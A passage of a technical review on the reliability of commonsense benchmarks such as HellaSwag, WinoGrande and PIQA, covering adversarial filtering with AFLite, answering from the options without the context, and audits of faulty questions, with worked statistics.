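RoBERTa's accuracy drops 30 points between the top and bottom rows, while human accuracy drops 10. The smaller training set explains little of RoBERTa's drop, since the model still scored 88.3% when trained on a random subset of the same size. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may delete genuinely easy questions, and suggest that future filters should also track human accuracy.

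Their evidence that filtering removes something harmful comes from other tests. They trained RoBERTa on all 550,000 SNLI examples, on a filtered set of 182,000 and on a random set of the same size, then tested each version on data with different biases. Filtering helped most on HANS, a test of sentence pairs that look as if one follows from the other because they share words. On questions where the second sentence repeats a run of words from the first but doesn't follow from it, accuracy was 28.2% with the full data, 19.6% with the random set and 46.3% with the filtered set. On the other two groups of questions, the filtered set improved on the full data by about 6 and 17 points, although the larger gain varied a lot between training runs.

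However, a model could also improve on HANS just by answering "no" more often, because in all the reported questions the second sentence does not follow from the first. On seven other categories of test question, the filtered set beat the full data in four and lost in three, never by more than three points. In the category that covers world knowledge and common sense, the random set did best, with 56.4% against 53.9% for the filtered set. On Adversarial NLI, whose writers tried to fool a model, the filtered set gave gains of 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points in the three rounds.

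In one experiment, training on a filtered 40% of the ImageNet photograph collection gave 10.4% accuracy on a set of unusual images, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the whole collection. Filtering can evidently improve a training set of a given size, but losing the deleted examples may lower accuracy more than filtering raises it.

### Eighteen adversaries

WinoGrande and the filtered SNLI were both made by filtering the training and test questions together. Phang and colleagues studied what happens when AFLite filters only the test questions. They trained the simple classifiers on training questions, used them to delete predictable test questions, and then evaluated models trained on the full training set. They repeated this with embeddings from 18 adversary models, ranging from a small network trained on a million words to DeBERTa, a large Microsoft model. They also evaluated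 separately trained copies of all 18 models on the resulting tests.

The team used four datasets. MNLI and SNLI test natural language inference, Cosmos QA asks commonsense questions about short passages, and SocialIQA asks about people's motives and reactions. None is a sentence completion benchmark. The team avoided datasets that a model had already filtered, which ruled out SWAG and HellaSwag.

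Stronger adversaries produced tests that were harder for nearly all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, on a test where guessing gets about a third right. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed far above chance. The weakest models, however, did slightly better on three of the datasets as the adversary improved. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak adversaries may leave behind questions that contradict simple rules of thumb, which weak models are especially likely to get wrong.

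The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. On MNLI and SNLI, strong adversaries changed it greatly. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but not in a consistent order. When the evaluated model and the adversary were copies of the same base model, the evaluated model typically fell several places and never rose.

For example, suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both are right on 850, each is right alone on 50, and both are wrong on the last 50. If a filter deletes every question that A answers correctly, 100 remain, on which A scores 0% and B scores 50%. If the filter uses B instead, the scores are reversed. Yet the models are equally accurate on the full set, and their answers haven't changed. AFLite's bias runs in the same direction but is less extreme, because its simple classifiers don't make exactly the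 same mistakes as a fully trained copy of the adversary.

People also disagreed more about the surviving questions. Five crowd workers had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test question, and at least three had to agree, so agreement could not fall below 60%. Agreement averaged 88.5% on the full MNLI test, about 91% on the questions AFLite deleted in its first round, and 73.2% on those that survived the strongest adversary. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the survivors were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Whatever the reason, simple accuracy counts only the majority label as correct, even when the workers disagreed.

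The results for Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are the most relevant to completion benchmarks, because these datasets also offer several answers about everyday situations. Based on these results, a filtered completion test would probably be harder for all but the weakest models and unfair to the adversary, but there is less reason to expect it to reorder the models completely. The finding about disagreement comes only from the inference datasets. It could also apply to completion tests, since the correct ending only has to be more plausible than the others, and people may disagree about which ending that is.

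### Why BERT-Large still came first on HellaSwag

BERT-Large seems to be a counterexample, since it was used to filter HellaSwag and still ranked first on it. Its competition may have been weak. The other models were an older GPT, a smaller BERT and several simpler networks, so the filtering could have handicapped BERT-Large without dropping it from first place. BERT-Large also trained on filtered HellaSwag questions, whereas the models in the study by Phang and colleagues trained on unfiltered ones. And crowd workers replaced many of HellaSwag's endings after filtering, a step that AFLite does not have.

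RoBERTa beat BERT-Large by 38 points on HellaSwag. On the unfiltered tests in Phang and colleagues' study, the large version of RoBERTa beat BERT-Large by 17 points on Cosmos QA, 12 on SocialIQA and 4 on MNLI. The much wider gap on HellaSwag is consistent with the filter having put BERT-Large at a special disadvantage. But the datasets differ in other ways too, and the comparison can't show how large that disadvantage was.

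### Bias or noise

Phang and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the unstable rankings. The choice of adversary may bias filtered tests, so that they can't be trusted to compare models. Or the rankings may be noisy, because a good filter leaves mainly questions that are very hard for all the models. When every model scores close to chance, a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

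Noise could easily affect how the models rank on MNLI. With eighteen models spread between 35% and 45%, adjacent scores are about 0.6 points apart on average. If 1,000 questions survived the filter, each score would have a margin of error of about three points either way. Phang and colleagues averaged over repeated training and filtering runs, but this doesn't remove the chance variation in which questions were in the original test.

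But noise can't be the whole explanation, because it would move a model up about as often as down, and models whose own base was used for the filtering never moved up. Adversarial NLI had a similar result. In its later rounds, people wrote questions specifically to fool RoBERTa-Large, which scored well below chance on them, while most other models scored at chance.

Splitting a filtered test randomly into halves and ranking the models on each could help distinguish noise from bias introduced by the adversary. If the rankings are mostly noise, they will differ between the halves. If the adversary has biased the test, the rankings will be similar on both halves but differ from those on a test filtered by a different adversary. Comparing the filtered test with equally large random subsets of the unfiltered test would also show how much the rankings change just because the test is shorter.

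Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, made that second comparison on TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions that pairs each question with a true and a false answer. They used AFLite to cut the test from 790 pairs to 476, with embeddings from a model that was not among the 14 they evaluated. The models' ranking on the full test had an average correlation of 0.951 with their ranking on the filtered set and 0.945 with their ranking on random subsets of the same size, where 1 means an identical order. The filter therefore changed the order no more than shortening the test did. This is only one dataset, and the models ranged from a shrunken GPT-2 to one with 14 billion parameters, so their order was hard to change. Still, the result suggests that filtering with an unrelated model can avoid much of the problem.

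In the same study, AFLite removed known cues less effectively than a filter that targeted them directly. After AFLite, a classifier given only six surface features of each answer, such as its length and use of negation, could still tell true answers from false ones to some extent. After the targeted filter, which left the same number of pairs, the classifier performed close to chance.

### Filtering against current language models

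Newer filters tend to use the answers of large language models directly instead of embeddings. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) applied one to CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge. The filter counts a question as easy if seven leading open models all answer it correctly with a probability above 0.8, and deletes all but a random tenth of the easy questions. It also removes some near-duplicates. Filtering reduced the test from 1,221 questions to 802. Qwen2-72B's score fell from 88.5% to 84.5%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 81.5% to 74.1%.

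Arithmetic alone explains nearly all of this. If a model has accuracy $a$ and a filter deletes a share $r$ of the questions, all of which the model had answered correctly, its new accuracy is

$$a' = \frac{a - r}{1 - r}$$

Deleting easy questions removed 27.6% of CommonsenseQA. With $r = 0.276$, the formula predicts scores of 84.1% for Qwen and 74.4% for Llama, both within half a point of the reported scores. The models' answers are the same as before and the filter only changes which ones count, so a drop of this kind is not evidence of weak robustness.

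The formula also shows why this filter changes rankings less than AFLite does. Every model in the filtering group loses the same number of correct answers, so deleting easy questions can't change their order. Across 29 models, including many outside the group, the order on the filtered test was almost the same as on the full one. But the harder test was no better than the full one at predicting which models people prefer in open conversation. It may also contain a larger share of faulty questions, because seven models will rarely all agree with a wrong answer key. The team tried to find such questions automatically, but the results were unsatisfactory.

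*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) tested whether this kind of filter is fair to models that weren't used to select the questions. It kept the 1,696 of 2,665 questions about Taiwan that at least one of seven models got wrong. It then left out each model in turn, repeated the selection with the other six, and tested the omitted model on the resulting questions. Mid-ranking models scored within three points of the average of the other six, stronger ones scored higher, and the models always ranked in the same order as on the full set.

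Filtering questions against a single model has mixed results. In *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a test about reading numerical data over time, questions that one Qwen model had missed were also harder for five other models, by 5 to 29 points. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), the filter removed legal questions that one model, Haiku, could answer from the options alone, but the strongest of the thirteen models tested could still exploit the options in the remaining questions.

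Pooling far more models should reduce the influence of any one of them. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) estimates the difficulty of WinoGrande's 1,267 development questions from the recorded answers of 5,000 language models, using a statistical model that assigns each question a difficulty and each language model an ability. A test builder could use such estimates to choose hard questions without choosing one particular model as the adversary. The estimates would still reflect only difficulty for models, and a question with the wrong answer marked as correct would appear very hard.

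## Spurious cues: what a model can answer without the context

Besides filtering out predictable questions, researchers can look for spurious cues directly. They usually do this with a partial-input test, removing the context and measuring how often a model still picks the correct ending. BERT did well on SWAG without the context, and much newer models do well on HellaSwag without it. Researchers disagree about what these results prove.

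### Cues and background plausibility

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the correct answer in a dataset but has nothing to do with the ability tested. Whether a feature predicts the answer is a matter of counting. Let $r$ be a rule that picks one of the endings $e_1, \dots, e_4$ without using the context, and let $y$ be the correct ending. The rule is predictive if, over the questions in the dataset,

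$$P\big(r(e_1, e_2, e_3, e_4) = y\big) > \tfrac{1}{4}$$

"Choose the ending with the fewest repeated words" could be such a rule. No accuracy figure can show whether it has anything to do with common sense; that requires a separate judgement.

Chizhov and colleagues quote a HellaSwag distractor, about replacing a car seat, that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". A model can reject this without the context, because the repetition would make it a bad ending anywhere. In their roofing question, one distractor has the man on the roof holding a Rubik's cube. That would be a good ending for a video about puzzles, so a model has to use the context to reject it.

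Many distractors have no obvious surface flaw but can still be rejected without the context. "Rides a horse using a hose", the example from SWAG, is grammatical and repeats nothing, but it fits hardly any context. To reject it, a model has to know something about horses and hoses. Such everyday knowledge is needed to judge background plausibility, the likelihood of an event regardless of what came before it. But a test full of such endings would measure whether a model can spot implausible events rather than whether it can tell what happens next.

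Chizhov and colleagues hold the strict view that a wrong ending should be wrong only because of how it relates to its context. On a more lenient view, the vinyl seats are a defect but the hose is not. A partial-input test can't show which view is right, because a model gets the same credit for rejecting either ending.

### Earlier searches for cues

The Winograd Schema Challenge needs a different test because its options are usually two names or nouns, which contain few clues by themselves. Trichelair and colleagues, who also ran the endings-only test on SWAG, judged that word association could be enough to answer 13.5% of the Winograd questions. In one, the speaker is sure that a map will show a building because "it" is very famous, and people call buildings famous more often than maps. The best model in the study, a version of GPT-2, got 91.9% of the word-association questions right and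 65.7% of the others.

They then swapped the two names wherever the sentence still made sense. In one question, Emma does not pass the ball to Janie although she sees that Janie is open, and the question is who sees. The correct answer is Emma before the swap and Janie after it. On the 131 questions that allowed a swap, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8%. It changed its answer, as it should have, in 63% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing and 44% for a combination of fourteen older language models. This method is more demanding than removing the context because the cue stays in place while the correct answer changes.

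The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) is closer to a completion test. Given a sentence, the model must choose which of two others is its likelier cause or effect. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) found superficial cues in the options and introduced Balanced COPA, which adds a mirrored version of every training question so that each word occurs equally often in correct and wrong options.

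Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, compared RoBERTa models trained on the two versions. The large model scored 90.5% on the easy part of the test and 83.9% on the hard part when trained on the original questions, and 90.0% and 88.1% when trained on the balanced ones. Only the hard score improved, as one would expect if the model trained on the original questions had relied partly on cues. Some of the gain may come from having more training questions, since the mirrored versions double their number. Even the model trained on the original questions was 34 points above guessing on the hard part, so it had learned much of the task as well as cues.

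In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco et al. (2021) stress-tested several prominent commonsense benchmarks and judged most of them problematic because the models relied on incidental features of the data. All these studies used either models trained on the benchmark or earlier, much smaller models. A model never trained on HellaSwag's questions has had no chance to learn how the distractors differ from real captions, so it might do badly without the context.

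### Removing the context from HellaSwag

Chizhov and colleagues tested this on all 10,042 validation questions with ten models, eight of them small and two with 32 billion parameters. In one version, they deleted the activity label and the context, leaving only the endings. In the other, they put a few lines of "Lorem ipsum" filler text where the context had been. They recorded each model's accuracy and its agreement, which is the share of questions on which it chose the same ending, right or wrong, with and without the real context.

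These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, under log-likelihood scoring with the context deleted:

| | Right without context | Wrong without context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with context | 43% | 19% | 62% |
| Wrong with context | 4% | 33% | 37% |
| Total | 47% | 52% | 99% |

The figures add up to 99% because of rounding. The 33% in the lower right consists of 26% on which the model chose the same wrong ending both times and 7% on which it chose two different wrong endings. Agreement is therefore 43% plus 26%, or 69%. Deleting the context lowered accuracy by 15 points, from 62% to 47%, which is still far above the 25% expected from guessing. When filler replaced the context, the model scored about 49%.

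The other models also beat guessing. Under log-likelihood scoring, their accuracy without the context ranged from 32% for a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 to 65% for OLMo 2 32B. Agreement averaged 68% over the twelve evaluations (the two large models count twice because the team scored them by both methods). With filler, it averaged 65%.

The models also tended to succeed on the same questions. Without the context, all ten answered the same 18% of questions correctly, and all ten missed another 25%. If their successes had been independent, each outcome would have occurred on well under 1% of questions. This suggests that some questions have endings that reveal the answer to almost any language model, while a somewhat larger group has endings that mislead them all. The second group may result from adversarial filtering, which kept distractors that a classifier had rated above the real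 ending.

Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the context is not decisive in about 68% of cases, and that HellaSwag therefore can't measure commonsense reasoning adequately. They also argue that memorised answers can't be the main cause, because the models repeat many of their wrong answers too.

### What agreement can and cannot show

Accuracy well above 25% without the context is hard to dispute, but agreement between a model's answers with and without the context is weaker evidence that the context plays no role. Suppose a model answers every question correctly with the context and 65% of them correctly without it. Its answers agree on exactly 65% of the questions, even if it uses the context every time, because on those questions the context and the endings support the same answer.

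Some agreement also arises by chance. Suppose a model's accuracy is $a$ with the context and $b$ without it, the two sets of answers are unrelated, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the three distractors. The expected agreement is then

$$A_{\text{chance}} = ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{3}$$

For Llama this gives 0.62 × 0.47 + 0.38 × 0.53 / 3, or about 36%. The next table applies the formula to the published results for the two large models as well.

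| Model and scoring method | Accuracy with context | Accuracy without | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, log-likelihood | 62% | 47% | 69% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, log-likelihood | 84% | 62% | 71% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 32B, log-likelihood | 87% | 65% | 74% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, generation | 92% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| OLMo 2 32B, generation | 86% | 50% | 50% | 45% |

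Agreement is almost the same in the first four rows, but how it compares with chance differs. Llama's agreement is nearly twice the level expected by chance. Under generation scoring, the agreement of both large models is only five points above chance, so it provides almost no evidence about whether they used the context.

When Llama chose a wrong ending with the context, it chose the same ending without the context about 70% of the time, compared with the 18% expected if the two answers were unrelated. Where the two answers matched, Llama's existing preference for an ending apparently outweighed the information it took from the context. This supports the criticism of HellaSwag as a test for small models.

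Of the questions that Llama gets wrong without the context, it answers about 37% correctly when given the context. The share is 68% for OLMo 2 32B under log-likelihood scoring and 83% for Qwen 2.5 32B under generation scoring. The larger models evidently use the context when the endings alone lead them to a wrong answer. An average agreement of 68% does not show this difference between models.

Agreement also doesn't measure how strongly a model favours its answer. Before the editing experiment described earlier, Srikanth and Rudinger compared two RoBERTa models on natural language inference, one given both sentences and the other only the second. The model given both was generally more confident in the correct label. The same comparison would be easy on HellaSwag, using the scoring rule that subtracts an ending's score without the context from its score with it. If the context raises the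 correct ending's score more than the distractors' scores, it has helped, even where the model's choice stays the same.

### Ending length

The length of an ending looks like a spurious cue. Llama 3.2 1B got 72% of HellaSwag questions right when the correct ending was the longest of the four and 59% when it was not.

This is partly because Chizhov and colleagues scored endings by average log-probability per token, which tends to rise with length. The first words of an ending are hard to predict, while later words are easier because they have more text before them. A short ending has few easy words to offset its hard ones, as with "falls asleep" in the invented kettle example. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens also favoured longer endings on HellaSwag.

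Chizhov and colleagues find that the correct ending is the longest in 23% of HellaSwag questions and the shortest in another 23%, although they also suggest that the generated distractors are often shorter than the real endings. A rule that always chose the longest ending would score 23%, slightly worse than guessing. Length hardly predicts the correct answer, so it is not a spurious cue in the sense defined above, at least in this simple form. Instead, the model and the scoring method have a length bias that helps on some questions and hurts on others. Weighted by 23% and 77%, the two accuracies of 0.72 and 0.59 average to the overall 0.62.

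The bias still matters for harder versions of HellaSwag. If the correct endings were made shorter and the distractors longer, Llama's score would probably fall even though the questions required the same knowledge. HellaSwag is particularly vulnerable because its endings vary so much in length. The difference between the longest and the shortest averages 43% of the longest, compared with 8% or less on the three other benchmarks the team examined.

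### Four benchmarks compared

Chizhov and colleagues packaged their checks as software called BenCheck and applied it to four benchmarks, using Google's Gemma 3 12B as the test model. One of these, PIQA, asks which of two ways of doing a practical task would work. Another, Global PIQA, is a more carefully edited, multilingual counterpart, and they used its 100 English questions.

| Benchmark | Guessing | With context | Context deleted | "Lorem ipsum" | Agreement, context deleted |
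|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% | 52.3% | 58.8% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% | 49.0% | 49.6% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% | 71.4% | 81.3% |
| Global PIQA | 50% | 84.6% | 79.7% | 70.0% | 77.0% |

The agreement figures are not comparable across the table, because two random answers agree half the time on a two-option test but only a quarter of the time on a four-option one. A more useful measure is the share of a model's lead over guessing that remains without the context. On HellaSwag, Gemma's lead falls from 54 points to 40, so about 73% remains. The share is similar on PIQA, at 74%, and higher on Global PIQA, at 86%. Better editing has evidently not made Global PIQA harder to answer from its options alone, although with 100 questions each score has a margin of error of about eight points.

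These shares depend on what replaces the context. With filler, about half of the lead remains on HellaSwag and just under 60% on the two PIQA tests. Besides withholding information, Latin filler could disturb the model's predictions because it is unusual before an English sentence. An empty space is also unusual, in a different way. A benchmark builder who reports only the filler result or only the empty-context result can make the same test look much better or worse.

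Models can't answer WinoGrande questions without the context. Chizhov and colleagues describe it as the only one of the four benchmarks robust to both tests, and point out that its options are single words. A name such as "Robert" or "Samuel" can't be ungrammatical or absurd, and without the sentence there is no reason to prefer one name to the other.

But Gemma scored only 58.9% on WinoGrande even with the sentence, nine points above guessing, so its score had little room to fall when the sentence was removed. A test with a random answer key would also pass this check. The result still reflects well on WinoGrande because people answer nearly all of its questions correctly, which shows that the full question contains the answer. Gemma's result can't show this. The way BenCheck put the questions may also have lowered Gemma's score, since RoBERTa, a far smaller model from 2019, scored about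 20 points higher on the test questions after training on the task.

Another BenCheck test replaces the correct option with "none of the above", which then becomes the correct answer. Gemma switched to the new option on only 5% to 8% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, depending on the benchmark, and on 24% to 32% of those it had got wrong. Chizhov and colleagues think that some distractors may be acceptable answers and that some of the official answers may be faulty. Another, more ordinary explanation for completion tests is that the model may still be following the usual rules by picking the most plausible of the three remaining endings.

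### Guessing the context from the endings

The main objection to reading these results as proof of cheating is that a good reasoner can infer a lot from the options alone. In the roofing question, two of the four endings are about roofs, so a person who hadn't seen the context would guess that the video is about roofing and drop the other two, which doubles the chance of being right.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models the answer options without the question on three benchmarks: HellaSwag, ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (questions from 57 academic subjects). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly scored higher than it would have by always giving the most frequent answer letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag. The models had not been trained specifically for this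 task and were given at most 25 solved examples, with ten for HellaSwag.

The first of the three explanations they tested was memorisation. A model that had memorised the answer letters should be able to give the right letter even when all four options are blank or are copies of the correct one. The models were barely above the baseline in one case and not above it in the others, so there was no strong sign of exact memorisation.

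The next experiment tested how much models gain from comparing the four options instead of judging each one alone. The models labeled each option true or false without seeing the others. A model that accepted two options, one of them correct, got half a point, since it would then have to guess between them. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so comparison must have helped. Results on HellaSwag were mixed. LLaMA did better with all four endings and no context than with the context and one ending at a time. Mixtral and Phi-2 did better judging the endings one at a time, perhaps because HellaSwag's long endings are hard to handle together.

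Lastly, the models had to guess the missing question from the options and then answer the question they had guessed. In 11 of 12 cases this worked better than answering an unrelated question from the same test, so the guesses contained useful information. On HellaSwag, three of the four models did better with a guessed context than with none. The researchers also read a sample of LLaMA's guesses on ARC. The guessed question had the same meaning as the original in 42% of the 43 cases where it was answerable and LLaMA chose the correct option, and in none of the cases where LLaMA chose a wrong option.

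Reconstructing a question from its possible answers takes real reasoning, but *Artifacts or Abduction* does not claim that this explains all of the models' accuracy without the context. The paper notes that HellaSwag, which had the highest scores without the context, was the only one of the three benchmarks with human-written correct answers and machine-written distractors. That difference in style is the kind of cue the strict critics have in mind. Nobody checked the guessed contexts on HellaSwag by hand, because its contexts are several sentences long and hard to interpret.

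The objection also applies only to some scoring methods. Under log-likelihood scoring, a model sees one ending at a time, so it can't infer the context from what the endings have in common. Llama 3.2 1B's 47% without the context, and OLMo 2 32B's 65%, must therefore come from properties of the single endings, such as fluency, length and background plausibility. Under generation scoring, the model sees all four endings, so part of Qwen 2.5 32B's 70% could well come from guessing the context.

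### Reasoning models that see only the options

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a useful but not fully reliable view of how they choose. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models the options without the questions on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. Reasoning improved accuracy in most of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the complete question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Letting a model reason for longer helped only slightly. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC without the questions.

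One researcher sorted 180 reasoning texts from ARC by the strategies in them, and another checked a sample. Some strategies were shallow, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for what the options had in common or tried to guess the question. Shallow reasoning was more common with wrong answers than with right ones. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original in 83% of the cases where a model answered correctly and 9% of those where it didn't.

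A model's written reasoning may not be what caused its answer. The researchers ran three checks on this, including planting obvious cues in the options to see whether the models would mention them. The models did, but the researchers still treat the written reasoning as tentative evidence. They also tried removing a cue from one question, which asked about heat-producing reactions and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, one model correctly chose the engine, reasoning that everything else belongs in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle. The cue in this case was shallow, and removing it did not make the full question harder for a person.

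None of these three benchmarks is a completion test, but a related group has since included HellaSwag in a wider audit, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026). *BenchMarker* counts a question as having a shortcut only if at least two of three strong models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) answer it correctly from the options alone, and the question they guess differs in meaning from the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models got 83% right from the options, but only 6% of the questions had shortcuts by this definition.

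The share with shortcuts was 31% on HellaSwag and no lower, at 34%, on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version that Chizhov and colleagues produced in 2025. An automatic judge decided whether the guessed and real questions matched, and it agreed with human labels 82% of the time across all the benchmarks.

The 31% figure is probably too high an estimate of spurious cues in completion tests. A model can often reconstruct an ARC question from its options, but many contexts could precede "begins shaving his face". A model might guess a man in a bathroom when the original context has a man talking to a camera, and the method could count this sensible inference as a shortcut. It would also count as a shortcut every question a model solved by background plausibility, such as those with the horse and the hose.

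The audit also compared ten models' accuracy on complete HellaSwag questions, between those flagged as having shortcuts and the rest. If shortcuts inflated scores, the models should have done better on the flagged questions, but they did slightly worse, scoring 74% on those and 79% on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the rest includes questions whose context the models had guessed correctly, and those may be especially easy. Still, deleting the flagged questions would have raised the models' average HellaSwag score slightly. Deleting flagged questions from all twelve benchmarks in the audit left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Models may be able to answer some flagged questions correctly without relying on the shortcut.

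For the same reason, Srikanth and Rudinger had called partial-input results "agnostic warning signs". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* also found that how much models rely on cues varies with the task and the data. A finding about inference questions or science exams therefore may not hold for HellaSwag.

### Taking the options away

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that the multiple-choice format itself is at fault, because any test that only requires a model to tell right answers from wrong ones will allow shortcuts. It proposes withholding the options, letting the model write its own answer, and having a second model judge whether that answer matches the reference. Several models changed rank when scored this way.

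The method works well for questions with one answer but poorly for completion tests, because a context such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano" has many good continuations. She might adjust the stool, look at the audience or begin to play, and only the last is close to the reference ending. Marking the others wrong would lower every model's score for a reason unrelated to common sense.

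*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple choice remained a good indicator of how models perform without options, as long as the models reasoned before seeing the options. This suggests a compromise for HellaSwag, in which a model writes down what it expects to happen before it sees the endings and then chooses the nearest one. The model could still reject the vinyl seats ending for its repetition, but its written prediction would show whether it had understood the context.

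## Faulty and memorised questions

Some HellaSwag questions are badly made. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a data-labelling company, discusses several in *HellaSwag or HellaBad?* (2022). In one, men are "standing in a large green field playing lacrosse" and "People is around the field" watching. The next sentence begins with "men", and the four endings have them:

- holding T-shirts and "watching int lacrosse playing"
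- giving interviews on a podium while a gymnast holds a microphone
- "running side to side of the ield playing lacrosse trying to score"
- "in a field running around playing lacrosse"

The third ending is labelled correct, but the fourth fits just as well, so a model that picks the fourth is marked wrong for a good answer. The typo "ield" in the third ending also lowers its log-likelihood score, because a misspelled word is improbable. The first ending makes the question easier, because its garbled wording lets a model reject it without any knowledge of lacrosse.

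Errors in the context or the correct ending tend to lower scores, while errors in the distractors tend to raise them. If a harder version of a test also fixes these errors, its scores can differ from the original's for reasons unrelated to robustness. Replacing garbled distractors with clean ones will probably lower scores, and fixing typos in the correct endings will probably raise them.

### How many questions are faulty

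In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 validation questions. For the paper's 2026 version, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, they repeated the check with Gemini 2.5 Flash and new instructions.

| Fault | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Language errors in the context | 39.7% | 30.9% |
| Language errors in the correct ending | 6.1% | 24.1% |
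| Language errors in at least one distractor | 39.4% | 68.6% |
| At least one nonsensical or implausible distractor | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| Other endings as good as the official one | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Official answer not the best | 3.7% | 1.1% |

Both models labelled most questions as having an absurd distractor and few as having a wrong official answer. Their rates of errors in the correct endings differed by a factor of four, so the exact percentages depend heavily on the annotator and the instructions.

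Two people then labelled 100 of the questions to check Gemini's work. On language errors, Gemini agreed with each person in 69% to 82% of cases, not far below the 73% to 86% agreement between the two people. On the best ending, it agreed with them in 89% and 95% of cases. This supports the low figure for wrong answers, although Gemini's instructions included the official answer, which may have made it less likely to choose a different one.

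The other two figures are much less reliable. The two people agreed only 40% of the time on whether a question had an implausible distractor, which is worse than chance given how often each of them said yes or no. Gemini agreed with one of them 79% of the time and with the other 47%. For endings as good as the official one, Chizhov and colleagues measured what share of the alternatives named by either annotator were named by both. This was 3% between Gemini and each person and 7% between the two people. They judged this category too subjective and left it out of their further analysis, so the 8.0% is little more than a guess.

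Chen estimated that 36% of questions are faulty, a figure Chizhov and colleagues cite as a 2023 result. Surge AI's workers found errors in 107 of 300 randomly chosen validation questions. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about five points either way, far too small to explain the gap between 36% and Gemini's 85%.

The main difference is in what counted as an error. Chen's workers flagged a question if another ending seemed at least as good as the official one, or if they could rule out a distractor without reading the context. They did not flag a question just for bad grammar in the context. Chen's figure also covers whole questions, while Gemini's percentages cover separate faults that often occur together, so they can't be added up. Claude, which looked for more kinds of fault, rated only 4.9% of questions as high quality.

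But Chen's second criterion resembles Gemini's test for implausible distractors, which by itself flagged more than twice as many questions. Chen's workers must have been more tolerant of odd endings, which isn't surprising given how little the two people in the later check agreed.

A third audit, Balepur and colleagues' *BenchMarker*, used a language model to check questions against 19 rules for writing exam questions, and the model flagged every HellaSwag question for breaking at least two. The rules come from higher education, and the researchers accept that some may not suit every benchmark. On their validation data, the best automatic judges matched human labels about 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "no flaw". The result is therefore better evidence that HellaSwag questions differ from exam questions than that they are all unusable.

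### What the faults do to scores

Chizhov and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on questions with a given fault:

| Questions | Llama 3.2 1B, log-likelihood | Qwen 2.5 32B, log-likelihood | Qwen 2.5 32B, generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 84% | 92% |
| Language errors in the context | 59% | 79% | 90% |
| Incoherent context | 54% | 73% | 86% |
| Language errors in the correct ending | 52% | 79% | 93% |
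| Incoherent correct ending | 38% | 59% | 81% |
| Language errors in a distractor | 65% | 86% | 93% |
| Implausible distractor | 64% | 86% | 93% |

If Llama gets 62% overall and 65% on the 68.6% of questions with language errors in a distractor, it must get about 55% on the rest. It therefore scores about ten points higher on questions with faulty distractors than on those without. Comparing the 65% with the overall score shows a gap of only three points, because most of the questions in the overall score also have faulty distractors.

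The last two columns show the same model under two scoring methods. When the correct ending contains language errors, Qwen's score drops five points under log-likelihood scoring but does not drop under generation scoring. This would be expected if typos lower scores mainly by making the text improbable. A model that can read all four endings can recognise the right one despite a missing letter.

These comparisons are between different questions, so they don't prove that the faults caused the differences. In Claude's annotation, 96% of the video-caption contexts had language errors, compared with 13% of the WikiHow ones, and models generally score lower on the caption questions. Some of the apparent effect of badly written contexts may therefore come from their source. A cleaner experiment would correct the errors and retest the same models on the corrected questions.

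Across their twelve benchmarks, Balepur and colleagues similarly found that models tended to do worse on questions with several writing errors. Removing the questions with errors changed the ranking of the models more than removing random questions did. They also warn about harder versions such as MMLU-Pro, a successor to the academic test MMLU that added distractors written by a language model. The new distractors lowered accuracy as intended, but some were implausible, and some questions now had more than one correct answer.

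### When several endings are good

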